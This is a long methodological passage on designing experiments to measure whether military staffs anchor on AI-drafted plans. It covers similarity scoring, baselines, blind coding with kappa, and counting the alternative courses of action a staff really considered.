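### Three replies and what they cost

The most direct reply is to tell staffs, in a note on the draft, that the experimenter chose the ford by lot and that experts consider both fords equally good. The draft's choice is then no evidence of which ford is better, so any remaining pull must have another cause. The wheel-of-fortune experiment suggests that some pull would remain, at least for numbers.

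The experimenter could give the note to only half the staffs. If the difference in results between the two drafts is 50 points without the note and 30 with it, up to 20 points may come from staffs treating the draft as evidence. However, the note also draws attention to the ford and may prompt a discussion that wouldn't otherwise have happened. To allow for that, the other half can receive a note that only lists the ford as a choice to review.

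A note telling officers that the draft's main axis was chosen at random makes the experiment much less realistic. No headquarters gives its staff such a plan, and officers who read the note may start to doubt the rest of the draft or guess what the experiment is about. The results show how staffs use a choice they know is arbitrary, but in practice they would seldom know.

A second reply is to make both options equally easy to choose. The experimenter can prepare routes, timetables and artillery plans for both fords and build a planning tool that switches between them with one click. The way people receive AI text can also affect how much of it they use. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared a chat window with a tool that attached each AI comment to the passage it concerned. Writers using the attached comments pasted fewer words and changed less of their documents, and the quality of their revisions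 was about the same.

Removing the extra effort may not be enough. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, some students could accept all eight suggestions with one click, and 32.3% of them did. Others had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, which took the same effort either way, and 30.8% still accepted all eight. But rejecting a suggestion about one's own essay is never much work, so this is weak evidence about a staff that would have to redo its timetable.

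Preparing both options also changes what the experiment measures. When a staff receives both a finished northern plan and a finished southern plan, seeing the second may weaken the influence of the first. In a real headquarters, somebody usually has to spend hours preparing the alternative. That work may be much of the reason staffs stay close to drafts, so a commander would want a study to include its effect.

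The experimenter can also ask staffs for their reasons, but asking may change their decisions. In Tao and colleagues' experiment with students, half of the suggestions were deliberately flawed. Students who had to justify each decision accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among those who only had to choose. Acceptance of the sound suggestions barely changed. Yet the reasons for accepting flawed suggestions were often as vague as "worth adding", or repeated the AI's claims about their benefits. In Brewer and colleagues' experiment, making doctors accountable for their judgements did not reduce anchoring. Writing a reason may help people notice flaws, but arbitrary features aren't flawed, so it may not affect whether staffs keep them.

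A staff that expects to defend its choice of ford will plan more carefully than a normal staff. Researchers can avoid this by asking for reasons only after the staff has handed in its final plan, but the officers may then make up a reason that played no part in the decision. Comparing the two groups' reasons is a partial check. If the staffs with the northern draft say they chose the northern ford because it offered better cover, and the staffs with the southern draft say the same about the southern ford, at least one group probably found its reason after the draft had settled the choice.

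## Scoring how closely final plans resemble the draft

Checking for planted flaws and arbitrary features leaves most of a draft's content unmeasured. A staff may also keep the draft's timetable, division of tasks or assessment of the enemy, and the experimenters may not have thought to check for these. Similarity scoring covers the whole plan, and a computer can do much of the work. Choosing what to compare is difficult, because two plans can use nearly the same words but send the battalions to different places.

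### Words, meanings and decisions

The simplest comparison is of wording. Jaccard overlap, which the botanist Paul Jaccard devised to compare the plants of Alpine districts, counts each distinct word once:

Jaccard overlap = words in both texts / words in either text

Suppose an AI draft says, "Second Battalion attacks across the northern ford at dawn." One staff changes only "northern" to "southern." The two versions contain ten distinct words and share eight of them, so the overlap is 0.8. Another staff keeps the decision but writes, "At first light, Second Battalion will assault over the northern ford." This sentence and the draft contain fourteen distinct words and share six, so the overlap is 0.43. The plan that moves the attack therefore scores almost twice as high as the one that only rewords the draft.

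Text embeddings are meant to capture meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows:

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A · B means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |A| is the length of arrow A. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A good model places "dawn" close to "first light", a similarity that word overlap can't detect.

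The third option is to ignore the prose and compare decisions. Someone reads each plan and records who does what, where, when and why. Research on automated planning offers a way to compare such lists. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, studied programs whose plans no longer fit the situation, and argued that there is value in keeping the new plan close to the old one. The usual measure of closeness in that field counts the actions found in only one of the two plans:

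plan distance = actions only in the draft + actions only in the final plan

Here is a small invented example.

| Unit | Draft | Final plan |
|---|---|---|
| Second Battalion | Attacks across the northern ford at dawn | Attacks across the southern ford at dawn |
| Engineers | Clear mines at the northern ford overnight | Clear mines at the southern ford overnight |
| First Battalion | Blocks the road east of the town from 0700 | Same |
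| Artillery | Shells the ridge at dawn | Same |
| Third Battalion | Waits at the farm as the reserve | Same |
| Drones | No task | Watch the northern ford from dawn |

Two actions appear only in the draft and three only in the final plan, so the distance is 5. Longer plans have more room to differ, so *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) divides by the number of distinct actions across both plans, which is eight here. The result is 5/8, or 0.625, which equals one minus the Jaccard overlap of the two lists of actions (3/8).

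The distance depends heavily on what counts as the same action. Moving the attack to the other ford accounts for four of the five differences, although it was one choice and its consequence. A coder who recorded units and tasks but not places would find only one difference, the drones. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) argues that a measure should tell plans apart by the information a human modeller would use. For a staff study, this means asking experienced planners, before anyone sees a final plan, which details make two decisions different.

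*Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) notes that this kind of distance ignores the order of actions. Unless the coder records times, a plan to take the town and then block the road would be at zero distance from a plan to do the same things in reverse order. Purpose can also be lost. Two staffs might both attack in the north, one to break through and the other to distract the enemy from the south, and their plans would look alike if the list left out the purpose.

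### What people would have written anyway

A similarity score of 0.68 may not mean that somebody followed a draft closely. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people read an O. Henry short story and do two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. They then scored how similar every response was to that task's AI suggestion, including responses from people who had never seen it.

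| What the score compares | Without the suggestion | With the suggestion | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words (Jaccard) | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Words tagged by part of speech (cosine) | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Meaning (embedding cosine) | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

The embedding score was 0.68 with the AI suggestion and 0.64 without it. The score was high even without the suggestion because everyone was writing about the same story, so about 95% of the 0.68 was not due to the AI. Military staffs share a mission, a map and forces, so their baseline would probably be even higher.

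The rise in word overlap is small too. If two texts each contain 100 distinct words, an overlap of 0.093 means they share about 17 words, and 0.108 means they share 19 or 20.

The increases in word overlap and embedding similarity were about the same size relative to how much the differences varied between participants (0.29 and 0.26 standard deviations, respectively). Their p-values fell on either side of the conventional threshold, but this doesn't show that the suggestion changed people's wording but not their meaning. Welzel and Vincent treat all four tests as exploratory.

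The two tasks gave different results. For a question about whether a character had chosen wisely, the suggestion was a complete answer, and word overlap rose from 0.104 to 0.128. For a rewrite of the final scene, it was only an outline, and overlap went from 0.082 to 0.087, which could easily be chance. Yet more people said they had used the outline (22) than the complete answer (15). An outline can steer a story without supplying many of its words, so word overlap may have missed much of its influence. A staff that takes its central idea from a draft and writes the order itself could escape the measure in the same way. (The task changed along with the type of suggestion, so either could explain the difference in overlap.)

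Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption" and use "overreliance" only where someone has shown that adoption does harm. Similarly, a staff's score minus the no-draft baseline measures the draft effect, part of which may be justified.

The baseline also has to be scored with the same measure. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared embedding scores with human ratings of how similar two sentences were. For pairs that people rated between 0 and 0.2, most of the models gave scores between 0.2 and 0.8, and one family gave scores between 0.6 and 1. Because a score of 0.7 from one model may mean the same as 0.3 from another, no general threshold exists above which a plan counts as copied.

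### Similarity among the final plans

If many brigades use the same AI tool, an enemy may care more about how much their plans resemble one another than about how closely each plan follows its draft. An experimenter can measure resemblance among plans by scoring the similarity of every pair of plans in the same arm and averaging the scores.

A plan's similarity to the draft can differ from its similarity to other staffs' plans. If a draft contains ten decisions, and one staff keeps only the first five while another keeps only the last five, both plans are fairly close to the draft but may have nothing in common with each other. If every staff rejects the draft's northern attack and goes south, the plans would resemble one another more than they resemble the draft.

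Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, measured similarity among texts in two randomised trials. In the first, 200 people each wrote a short story of 250–350 words. In the second, 400 people each wrote a pitch of 100–125 words for a digital camera. Half the participants in each trial had an AI assistant, which they had to use at least once but could use however they liked. Most asked it for at least one complete draft (91% of story writers and 83% of pitch writers).

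The AI's first drafts were strikingly similar to one another, and many of the stories opened with the narrator waking up somewhere. People then rewrote them, asked for changes or started again. Measured by embeddings, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar than the final texts. But the editing didn't restore all the variety. Across both trials and seven embedding models, the texts written with AI were significantly more alike than those written without it in 19 of 28 tests.

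The choice of measure changed the conclusion about whether editing solved the problem. In the stories, the measures of wording showed no remaining difference between people with and without AI, but most of the embedding measures still showed one. Jo and Raghavan think people varied the phrasing but kept more of the AI's narrative structure and style.

The experiment also varied what people thought they would be paid for. Half the participants were told that the most original texts would earn a bonus, and the other half that anyone who met a standard of technical quality would earn one. (In fact everyone received the same bonus afterwards.) The researchers calculated how much of the first drafts' extra similarity survived in the final texts:

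share retained = (final texts with AI − texts without AI) / (first AI drafts − texts without AI)

Each term is the average similarity within that group. For the camera pitches, one widely used embedding model gives 0.117/0.173, or 68%, when people expected payment for quality, and 0.030/0.157, or 19%, when they expected payment for originality. These percentages have margins of error of more than 20 percentage points either way, but pitches from people with AI were significantly more varied under the originality bonus on six of the seven embedding models. For the stories, the share was 32% when people expected payment for quality and 20% when they expected payment for originality, a difference that could be due to chance.

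Participants who expected to be paid for originality still used the AI but kept less of its text. Jo and Raghavan divided each final text into overlapping runs of consecutive words, three words long for the pitches, and calculated the share that had appeared in the AI's output but not in the participant's own request. The median was 87% for those paid for quality and 67% for those paid for originality. The latter group's writing was also more varied and slightly worse by the technical standard. The lower quality didn't account for the added variety, which appeared even among pitches with the same quality score.

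A staff college's grading already gives officers an incentive of this kind. Staffs that expect marks for correct doctrinal format may stay closer to an AI draft than staffs that expect to face a clever opponent in a wargame. The experimenter should therefore tell every arm the same thing about how the college will judge the plans, and report what that was. If the study is meant to predict behaviour in a real headquarters, the wargame is probably the better incentive. However, the bonuses also differed in that only the originality bonus was a competition for a few prizes, so competition itself may have had some effect.

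The trials also recorded each participant's text every five seconds. In the story trial, texts written with AI grew steadily more varied during the session, and the two bonus groups began to separate after about twelve minutes, when many people had moved from asking for drafts to editing them. This suggests that the originality bonus changed what people did with the drafts more than it changed the drafts they asked for. Scoring only the final texts would have missed this. For a three-day staff exercise, saving a version every hour would be enough. Jo and Raghavan could score only stories that had reached 200 words, and the first people to get there may have been those who pasted in a draft, so early snapshots should be read with some caution.

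Twenty plans make 190 pairs, but they are the work of only twenty staffs, and one unusual plan affects nineteen of the pairs. Treating the pairs as independent results would make the findings look far more certain than they are. Jo and Raghavan used a jackknife, which repeats the calculation with one participant left out each time and uses the variation between the results to estimate the error. The same method applies directly to staffs, with one staff left out each time.

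Averages can also hide a split between two kinds of user. In the story trial, most participants kept either a great deal of the AI's text or very little, and those who kept little wrote texts that varied about as much as those of people without AI. A study should therefore publish every staff's score, as with the anchoring index.

The formula for the share retained is simpler when every staff receives the same draft, because identical drafts have a similarity of 1. Suppose plans from staffs with the draft have an average similarity of 0.55 to one another, and plans from staffs without it average 0.40. The share retained is (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 25%.

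### Shared doctrine and format

Officers learn to write orders in a fixed format with standard phrases, and much of an order restates what higher headquarters has already said. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) describes writing the section on movement and manoeuvre as mostly synthesising and rephrasing existing information. Two staffs can therefore disagree about the whole operation and still write pages of matching text.

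Subtracting the baseline partly solves this problem, because staffs without the draft use the same format. But the shared text also shrinks the difference between the two groups. Suppose the passages that contain real decisions use 40 distinct words across the draft and the final plan. If 10 of these words appear in both documents for staffs without the draft, and 20 for staffs that had it, the overlap scores are 0.25 and 0.50. Now add 100 words of standard headings and phrases that appear in every plan. The scores become 110/140 and 120/140, or 0.79 and 0.86. The added text has cut the difference from 25 points to 7 without any change in the staffs' decisions.

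The experimenter can remove headings, unit lists and standard paragraphs before scoring. The experimenter can also adapt the rule that Jo and Raghavan used for participants' requests to the mission documents, so that a phrase shared by the draft and the final plan doesn't count as copied if it already appears in the order from higher headquarters.

### Polish and rewording

A staff can reword a plan without changing its substance, or change its substance with little rewording. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analysed keystroke records from 869 sessions in which people edited abstracts of computer science papers, some written by the papers' authors and some by AI. Among editors with at least a master's degree, those who knew that a text came from AI restructured less (down 16 percentage points) and substituted words and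 phrases more (up 19 points) than those who didn't know.

If officers behave like this, an AI label on a draft could lower the word overlap while leaving the draft's structure in place. An experimenter who relied on wording would conclude that the label had made staffs more independent. The amount of editing is a poor guide here too, as it was for the doctors' replies. The average session contained about 300 edits, yet measurable differences between the AI and human abstracts remained.

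Staffs may also use a language model to polish an order they wrote themselves, which could make the prose resemble an AI draft they had rejected and could also alter the content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared how people revised 86 essays after expert feedback with how language models revised the same essays. The models' versions differed greatly from both the originals and the human revisions. In a separate comparison, heavy use of AI led to a 70% change in the essays' stance, from for or against to neutral. In an order, the same tendency might turn "hold the bridge at all costs" into "maintain control of the bridge". The experimenter can avoid most of this confusion by scoring the last version before the polishing, or by giving every arm the same rule about using AI to edit.

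### Reversed decisions and changed numbers

Embeddings, which are meant to capture meaning regardless of wording, can miss the most important change, a reversal of meaning. Cao compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. One model gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Eight of the nine models rated the negation closer, and the ninth gave a tie. The models did better on a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as very similar. There they rated the second sentence closer to the first than the negation 77% of the time, but the negation still came out closer in nearly a quarter of cases.

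Length doesn't cure this. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of two versions of a long sentence about the funding of research grants, which differed by two words and had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98. According to *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026), the weakness comes from squeezing everything a text says into a single direction, and swapped roles cause trouble as well as negation. "First Battalion supports Second Battalion" and "Second Battalion supports First Battalion" are different plans. (Jaccard overlap does even worse here and gives them a perfect 1.)

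Newer embedding models have a similar weakness with computer code, where one small change can also break a program. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) tested whether these models place a request for a program closer to correct code than to slightly broken copies. At least one broken copy scored higher than the correct code in 67% of cases with Gemini Embedding 2 and 78% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. A request could have several broken copies, so chance would produce many of these errors, but the scores were so close that they barely distinguished working code from broken code.

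Embedding similarity also handles numbers poorly, and a plan is full of times, distances and force sizes. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of 24 models, the similarity between numbers depended more on how they were written than on their value. A similarity score could therefore treat a ten-hour delay to an attack, from 0600 to 1600, as a smaller change than a one-minute delay from 0559 to 0600, because the first changes one digit and the second changes three.

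### What the map shows

A text similarity score misses much of a plan because it doesn't cover what is drawn on the map. An order may say only that a company will "occupy positions as shown on the overlay", so two plans can share that sentence even if they put the company in different places.

*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), by Schubert, Hansen and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, includes a way to measure the difference between two sets of unit positions. Their program searches for good ways to place up to 16 platoons in 14 numbered boxes on a map of a peninsula north-east of Stockholm. It generates thousands of placements, many nearly identical, so it groups similar ones before showing them to a commander. Part of its comparison is the number of platoons that two placements put in different boxes, divided by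 the total number of platoons. If a draft places seven platoons and the staff moves two of them to other boxes, the difference is 2/7, or 0.29.

Counting the platoons that the final plan puts in a different area from the draft works for any plan that an experimenter can divide into areas, but it treats a move to the next area the same as a move across the map. Adding up the road distance between each platoon's draft and final positions would correct that. The experimenter also has to decide whether platoons are interchangeable. If two identical tank platoons swap places, counting by name gives two differences, even though the two plans would look the same to the enemy.

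### Combining the measures

The coded list of decisions should be the main measure, because it comes closest to what a commander means by calling two plans different. The list should include positions from the map. The experimenter should write it and choose the similarity formula before the exercise, since anyone who tries a dozen formulas afterwards will probably find one that gives the answer they want.

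Reporting two figures from the list helps, one for the few decisions that define the plan, such as the main attack, its purpose, the order of the phases and the use of the reserve, and one for everything else. In a single total, small tasks can outweigh the main idea. *Behaviour Planning* (2024) describes the same problem in automated planning, where a measure based on actions can rate one set of plans as more varied than another even though the first contains fewer distinct kinds of behaviour.

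Word overlap is a useful second measure because it shows whether staffs worked from the draft's text. If staffs with the draft score far above the baseline for wording but no higher for decisions, they probably used the draft as a template for their own operation. If they score higher for decisions but not for wording, they may have kept the draft's plan and rewritten the text, which a plagiarism checker would miss.

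Embeddings are better suited to finding plans to examine more closely. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) recommends using them this way for applications to use scientific equipment. The embedding model flags the most similar pairs, a language model summarises how they differ, and an expert checks the result. The highest-scoring pair between two application rounds was a proposal and its revised resubmission. In a staff study, the same procedure could reveal borrowed ideas that the coding form does not cover, such as an unusual assumption about the enemy. The expert would also need to check some low-scoring pairs to find borrowing that the embeddings had missed.

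Experimenters should test any automatic score on changes of known importance before using it. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* tested a measure this way. The measure matches two texts word by word using embeddings and scores identical texts as 0. The average score was 0.08 when words were replaced with synonyms, 0.17 when words or sentences were reordered, and 0.37 when the whole meaning changed but the form stayed the same. The researchers then treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in meaning.

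Those figures come from short answers to general questions, and a staff will seldom reverse everything in a draft. The same test showed that adding one irrelevant sentence mattered less in longer texts, so a single reversed decision in a twenty-page order might barely affect the score. The experimenter should therefore make test copies of the actual draft. One copy could keep every decision but change the wording throughout. Another could keep the wording but move the main attack to the other ford, and a third could delay the attack by ten hours. If either of the last two scores as closer to the draft than the reworded copy does, the automatic score can't measure whether staffs kept the draft's decisions.

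### Checking against blind human coding

The final check is whether the automatic scores agree with the judgments of people who read the plans. The easier method is to have readers fill in the same form for every plan, recording details such as where the main attack goes and when it starts, and have a computer count the matches. Asking readers to rate how similar two plans are works poorly because they tire and find it hard to stay consistent over a large set.

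The coders shouldn't know which arm a plan came from, because someone who knows that a staff had the draft may read a vague sentence as agreement with it. The experimenter can retype the plans into one template, shuffle them, and include the AI draft among them without telling the coders. Two coders should separately score at least some of the plans, so that their disagreements show where the scoring form is unclear.

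Simple agreement between coders can mislead when most plans make the same choice. If two coders agree on 90% of the entries but would agree on 80% by chance, they have achieved only half of the possible improvement on chance:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.5 on the direction of the main attack would suggest that the form needs rewriting, or that some plans are too vague to code.

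A language model could fill in the forms for a larger study, with people coding a random sample as a check. Jo and Raghavan used a model to grade the technical quality of their texts and had one person grade 40 of the 200 stories by the same rules. The two total scores, on a scale from 2 to 8, matched exactly for 62.5% of those stories and were within one point for 97.5%. This agreement is reasonable for comparing group averages, but with only one human grader, there is no way to tell whether two people would have agreed more often.

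The check against human coders has to cover plans from every arm, and the experimenter should look at each arm separately. If an automatic score only recognises the style of AI prose, it will still seem to agree with the coders across the whole study, because staffs that had the draft will tend to produce plans with more of that style and more of the draft's decisions. Within that group, however, the score may be unrelated to which staffs kept the northern attack.

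## Counting the alternatives a staff really considered

A staff whose final plan matches the AI draft in every main decision may have worked out two other operations and found them worse, or may never have considered an alternative. Similarity scores can't distinguish these cases, so the experimenter has to find out what else the officers considered. The number of courses of action on the slide they brief to the commander is the easiest evidence to collect, but it shows very little about which alternatives they really considered.

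### Options added to fill the slide

Under the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), planners with enough time try to develop several courses of action, and the commander, chief of staff or planning lead can set the number. If the commander in an exercise asks for three, staffs in every experimental arm will probably brief three, however the AI draft affected their thinking.

Some of the three COAs may be there only to make up the number. Officers use the term "throwaway COA" for an option they expect the commander to reject. Chersicla (2023), in *A Lesson from History*, says planners may present one because they want to steer the commander towards a favourite, believe they already know what the commander wants, or have run out of time. An AI draft that arrives with the mission gives the staff a ready-made favourite, so throwaways could be most common among the staffs that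 the draft has anchored.

Language models also let a staff fill a slide with options in minutes. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) lists the ability to generate multiple courses of action among the benefits of tools such as COA-GPT. It also recounts how units in Vietnam exaggerated the enemy body count to please their superiors once it became a measure of progress. A staff that knew researchers were counting its options could use a language model to inflate the total with much less effort.

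Chersicla's example is Nicias, an Athenian general who opposed the invasion of Sicily in 415 BC. He described an enormous and expensive force, hoping to put the voters off, but they liked the idea and sent him with the expedition. Decision-makers can therefore take seriously an option that its presenters meant as a throwaway. In a study of anchoring in staffs, the coder should judge whether the staff considered the option a real choice.

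### The doctrinal screening tests

Armies already have tests for whether a course of action deserves the commander's time. The American and NATO versions are close.

| Test | U.S. Army question | What the NATO version adds or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Can the force do it with the resources available? | Also considers time, space and the operating environment |
| Acceptable | Is it worth the cost or risk? | Costs include casualties, effects on society and likely media reaction |
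| Suitable | Does it solve the problem, legally and ethically? | Must accomplish the mission and follow the planning guidance |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ significantly from the other options? | Called "exclusivity"; the difference must make its comparative advantages and disadvantages clear |
| Complete | Does it cover the critical aspects from start to finish? | Must say who, what, when, where, why and roughly how, and conform to doctrine |

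These tests help remove bad options, but an option that nobody takes seriously can pass all five. A slow attack with heavy losses may be possible, lawful, complete and quite unlike the staff's favourite, even if no officer ever intended to recommend it.

The slide can also leave out an option that the staff took seriously. Under NATO doctrine, staffs adjust or reject any course of action that fails a test, and they don't present the rejected ones. Suppose a staff spends a morning planning a helicopter assault, finds that it has too few helicopters, and drops the idea. Someone who saw only the slide wouldn't know that the officers had seriously considered this option.

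### Criteria a coder can apply

A coder should ask what the staff did with each option. An option should count as genuinely considered if it differed from the others in a main decision, if the staff developed it beyond a sentence, tested it against the enemy's likely response, and stated an advantage, and if it was still open when evaluation began.

For the main decision, the coder can use the short list that the experimenter wrote for similarity scoring: the main attack, its purpose, the order of the phases and the use of the reserve. This list misses some differences between options. The U.S. Army's *Risk-Decision Methodology* has planners think of broad counters to each risk before they assign any units. For example, artillery could suppress the enemy's air defences, or a deception plan could draw the enemy's attention elsewhere. An option that uses suppression differs in substance from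 one that uses deception, but not from one that only assigns the same suppression to different batteries. The coder can usually tell from the saved versions of each option whether a difference is one of substance.

How developed an option must be before it counts is partly a judgment call. A finished American course of action has a sketch and a statement of who does what, where, when and why for each subordinate unit. That is too much to require of an option the staff dropped halfway, so the coder might require only a unit, a place and a time for the main attack and for at least one supporting task. Version histories show which options in typed plans met that standard, but much of the early work happens on whiteboards. The Army guide recommends sketching in a format that is easy to change and moving units around as sticky notes, which helps planning but can erase earlier options before researchers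 see them. *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* (Fallesen, 1993) found that staffs did not always record the concepts they considered, or remember them later as possible contingency actions. A camera that photographs the boards every few minutes would recover most of these concepts.

Testing an option against the enemy ideally means playing it out against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy responses. A more practical minimum is that someone names a likely response and says what it would do to the plan. Recordings of the discussion and the wargame show whether this happened. Many options will not meet even this minimum. In From the Green Notebook's *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T* (2018), a former Army trainer describes operations officers who skip ahead to developing courses of action "without regard for enemy actions". The coder should therefore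 apply this criterion to the chosen option too. If the staff didn't test that option either, it planned carelessly, which is a different problem from favouring the draft.

The advantage counts only if an officer said before the decision that the option would do something better than a rival. A staff that lists only the drawbacks of the southern ford may just be explaining a choice it has already made. The comparison chart is good evidence if its saved versions show when each entry appeared. An advantage typed ten minutes before the briefing deserves less weight than one the officers argued over the day before.

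The hardest thing to judge is whether an option was still open. A staff can have a favourite and still be willing to change its mind, so the coder needs some sign that it had stopped choosing. The commander may have ruled the option out in the planning guidance, or an officer may have said on the recording that they needed one more option for the slide. If tool logs show that an officer asked the model at noon to expand the northern attack into a full order, and the staff began comparing options at three, the comparison probably came too late to matter. The coder can also check version histories to see whether anyone rewrote the evaluation criteria after a favourite emerged. Under the Army guide, staffs develop these criteria during mission analysis or with the commander's planning guidance, to remove a source of bias.

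### Four briefed options, two genuine ones

In this invented example, a staff received an AI draft that attacks across the northern ford, and briefed four options to its commander.

| Briefed option | Different main decision | Developed | Tested against enemy | Advantage stated | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Attack across the northern ford at dawn (the draft) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
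| B. The same attack an hour earlier, with two battalions exchanging tasks | No, same as A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C. Cross at the southern ford while smoke and artillery suggest an attack in the north | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D. Land by helicopter behind the town | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Option B is carefully worked out, but it is the same operation as A, so the two count as one. Option D is a sentence and an arrow on a map. According to the tool log, an officer asked the model for "one more distinct COA" forty minutes before the briefing, when two other officers were already writing the order for the northern attack.

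That leaves A and C. Since A is the draft, the staff considered one alternative to it. The coder should then search the records for options that never appeared on the slide. If the whiteboard photographs showed a bridging operation in the east that met all five criteria before the officers abandoned it, the total number of options, including the draft, would rise to three.

A study should report both how many genuine options each staff considered and how many of those it developed itself. Staffs with a draft are given their first option, as the pilots with computed routes apparently were, so the total is biased in their favor. Counting only the options a staff developed itself has the opposite bias, because a staff without a draft has to develop at least one to have a plan. If staffs with the draft average 1.8 genuine options in total, including the one they were given, and staffs without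 it average 2.6, the draft has probably narrowed the search.

### Gaps in the records

According to the Army guide, the whole staff can develop each option together, or separate teams can each take one, which is faster but leaves each team unaware of what the others are doing. Separate teams need a recorder in each room. If three captains build an option and nobody else examines it, it is also unclear whether the staff considered it. It seems reasonable to count such an option only if someone outside the team evaluated it, because Fallesen's review includes findings that staffs shared as little as 17% of the significant information they had.

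Sixteen officers in one room can't all think aloud, as the pilots did in the flight-planning experiment, but recording their ordinary conversation serves much of the same purpose. A planner working alone could think aloud. Both methods miss unspoken thoughts, such as when an officer silently considers the southern ford and rejects it.

Asking officers what else they considered may not give an accurate count, because people can be wrong about this even when they answer honestly.

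### Chess players who kept looking at their first idea

The best evidence comes from chess. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, tracked the eye movements of expert players as they looked for the quickest win in a position with two winning sequences. One was the smothered mate, a well-known sequence that took five moves, and the other was less familiar but took three.

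In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010), the players were Candidate Masters, three standard deviations above the average player. (*Einstellung* is German for a mental set, here the way a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one.) They spotted the smothered mate and said they then looked for something shorter, but none of them found the three-move win. They looked mostly at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter win.

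A second group of Candidate Masters saw the same position with one bishop moved, which made the smothered mate impossible. All of them found the three-move solution, so it was well within the ability of players at this level. The first group missed it because they had already found the smothered mate.

An interviewer would have recorded that every player in the first group searched for alternatives. The players apparently believed they had, so asking them to be honest wouldn't have helped. A staff may likewise be sincere but wrong when it says it kept an open mind about the southern ford.

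Greater skill reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a related experiment, all the Candidate Masters, 82% of the Masters and half of the International Masters missed the shorter win. Everyone who missed it found it once the bishop had moved. But players who had already seen the original position took 78 seconds to solve the changed one, while players of similar skill who had not seen the original took 37 seconds. If staffs behave similarly, taking a draft away halfway through planning would not undo its influence.

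In these experiments, the first idea came from the player's own memory rather than from a draft supplied by someone else. Gaze is also an imperfect guide to thought, since an officer may look at the draft for an hour because she is checking it for mistakes. The chess researchers could rule out a productive search because they knew which squares held the better solution, but a military plan has no equivalent. If each option has its own screen or window, eye tracking can still show that an officer who reported comparing two options never looked at the second one.

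Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that players who chose a familiar move that was good but not the best kept looking at it throughout. But when the familiar move was a blunder, every expert avoided it, and their gaze gradually moved elsewhere. An AI draft with an obvious mistake could therefore push a staff to look for alternatives, which may make it unsuitable for studying how drafts narrow a search. Experimenters should also count alternatives among staffs that received a sound draft.

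Interviews remain useful for learning what other records can't show, such as whether the officers thought the commander had already decided. But the officers' counts of the options they considered are evidence of what they believe they did, which may differ from what they did.

### Agreement between coders

Two coders should judge every option separately, because criteria such as "still open" leave room for opinion. Kappa (in full Cohen's kappa, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen) works here as it does for coded plans, but the experimenter first has to calculate how often the coders would agree by chance. Suppose they classify 60 briefed options:

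| | Second coder: genuine | Second coder: not genuine |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: genuine** | 24 | 8 |
| **First coder: not genuine** | 4 | 24 |

They agree on 48 of the 60, or 80%. To find the agreement expected by chance, take how often each coder uses each answer. The first calls 32 options genuine (53%) and the second 28 (47%). If they had handed out these answers at random, both would have said "genuine" 25% of the time (0.53 × 0.47) and both would have said "not genuine" another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%:

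kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

If each coder had instead called 52 of the 60 options genuine, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.13. The coders were looking for throwaways, and they would agree on only 2.

Calculating kappa for each criterion, as well as for the final verdict, shows the experimenter which rules to rewrite. If kappa is 0.85 for the main decision and 0.30 for whether the option was still open, the second rule needs rewriting. If rewriting it doesn't help, the study can report the count with and without that criterion.

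Kappa also assumes that both coders are judging the same list of options. Slides provide that list, but two people who search three days of recordings for unbriefed options will produce different lists. A third person should compile one list for both coders, including doubtful cases.

Keeping the coders from knowing which arm a staff was in takes some work, because officers on the recordings will talk about "the AI's plan". Someone other than the coders can prepare transcripts that call the draft "option 1" and give the same label to the first option produced by a staff without a draft. Coders will still sometimes guess the arm.

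### How staffs judge the alternatives

A staff could meet all five criteria for three options and still judge the draft less critically than the alternatives. In the flight-planning experiment, the group that explored most also accepted the poor suggestion most often, so a study has to count the alternatives and also examine how staffs judge them.

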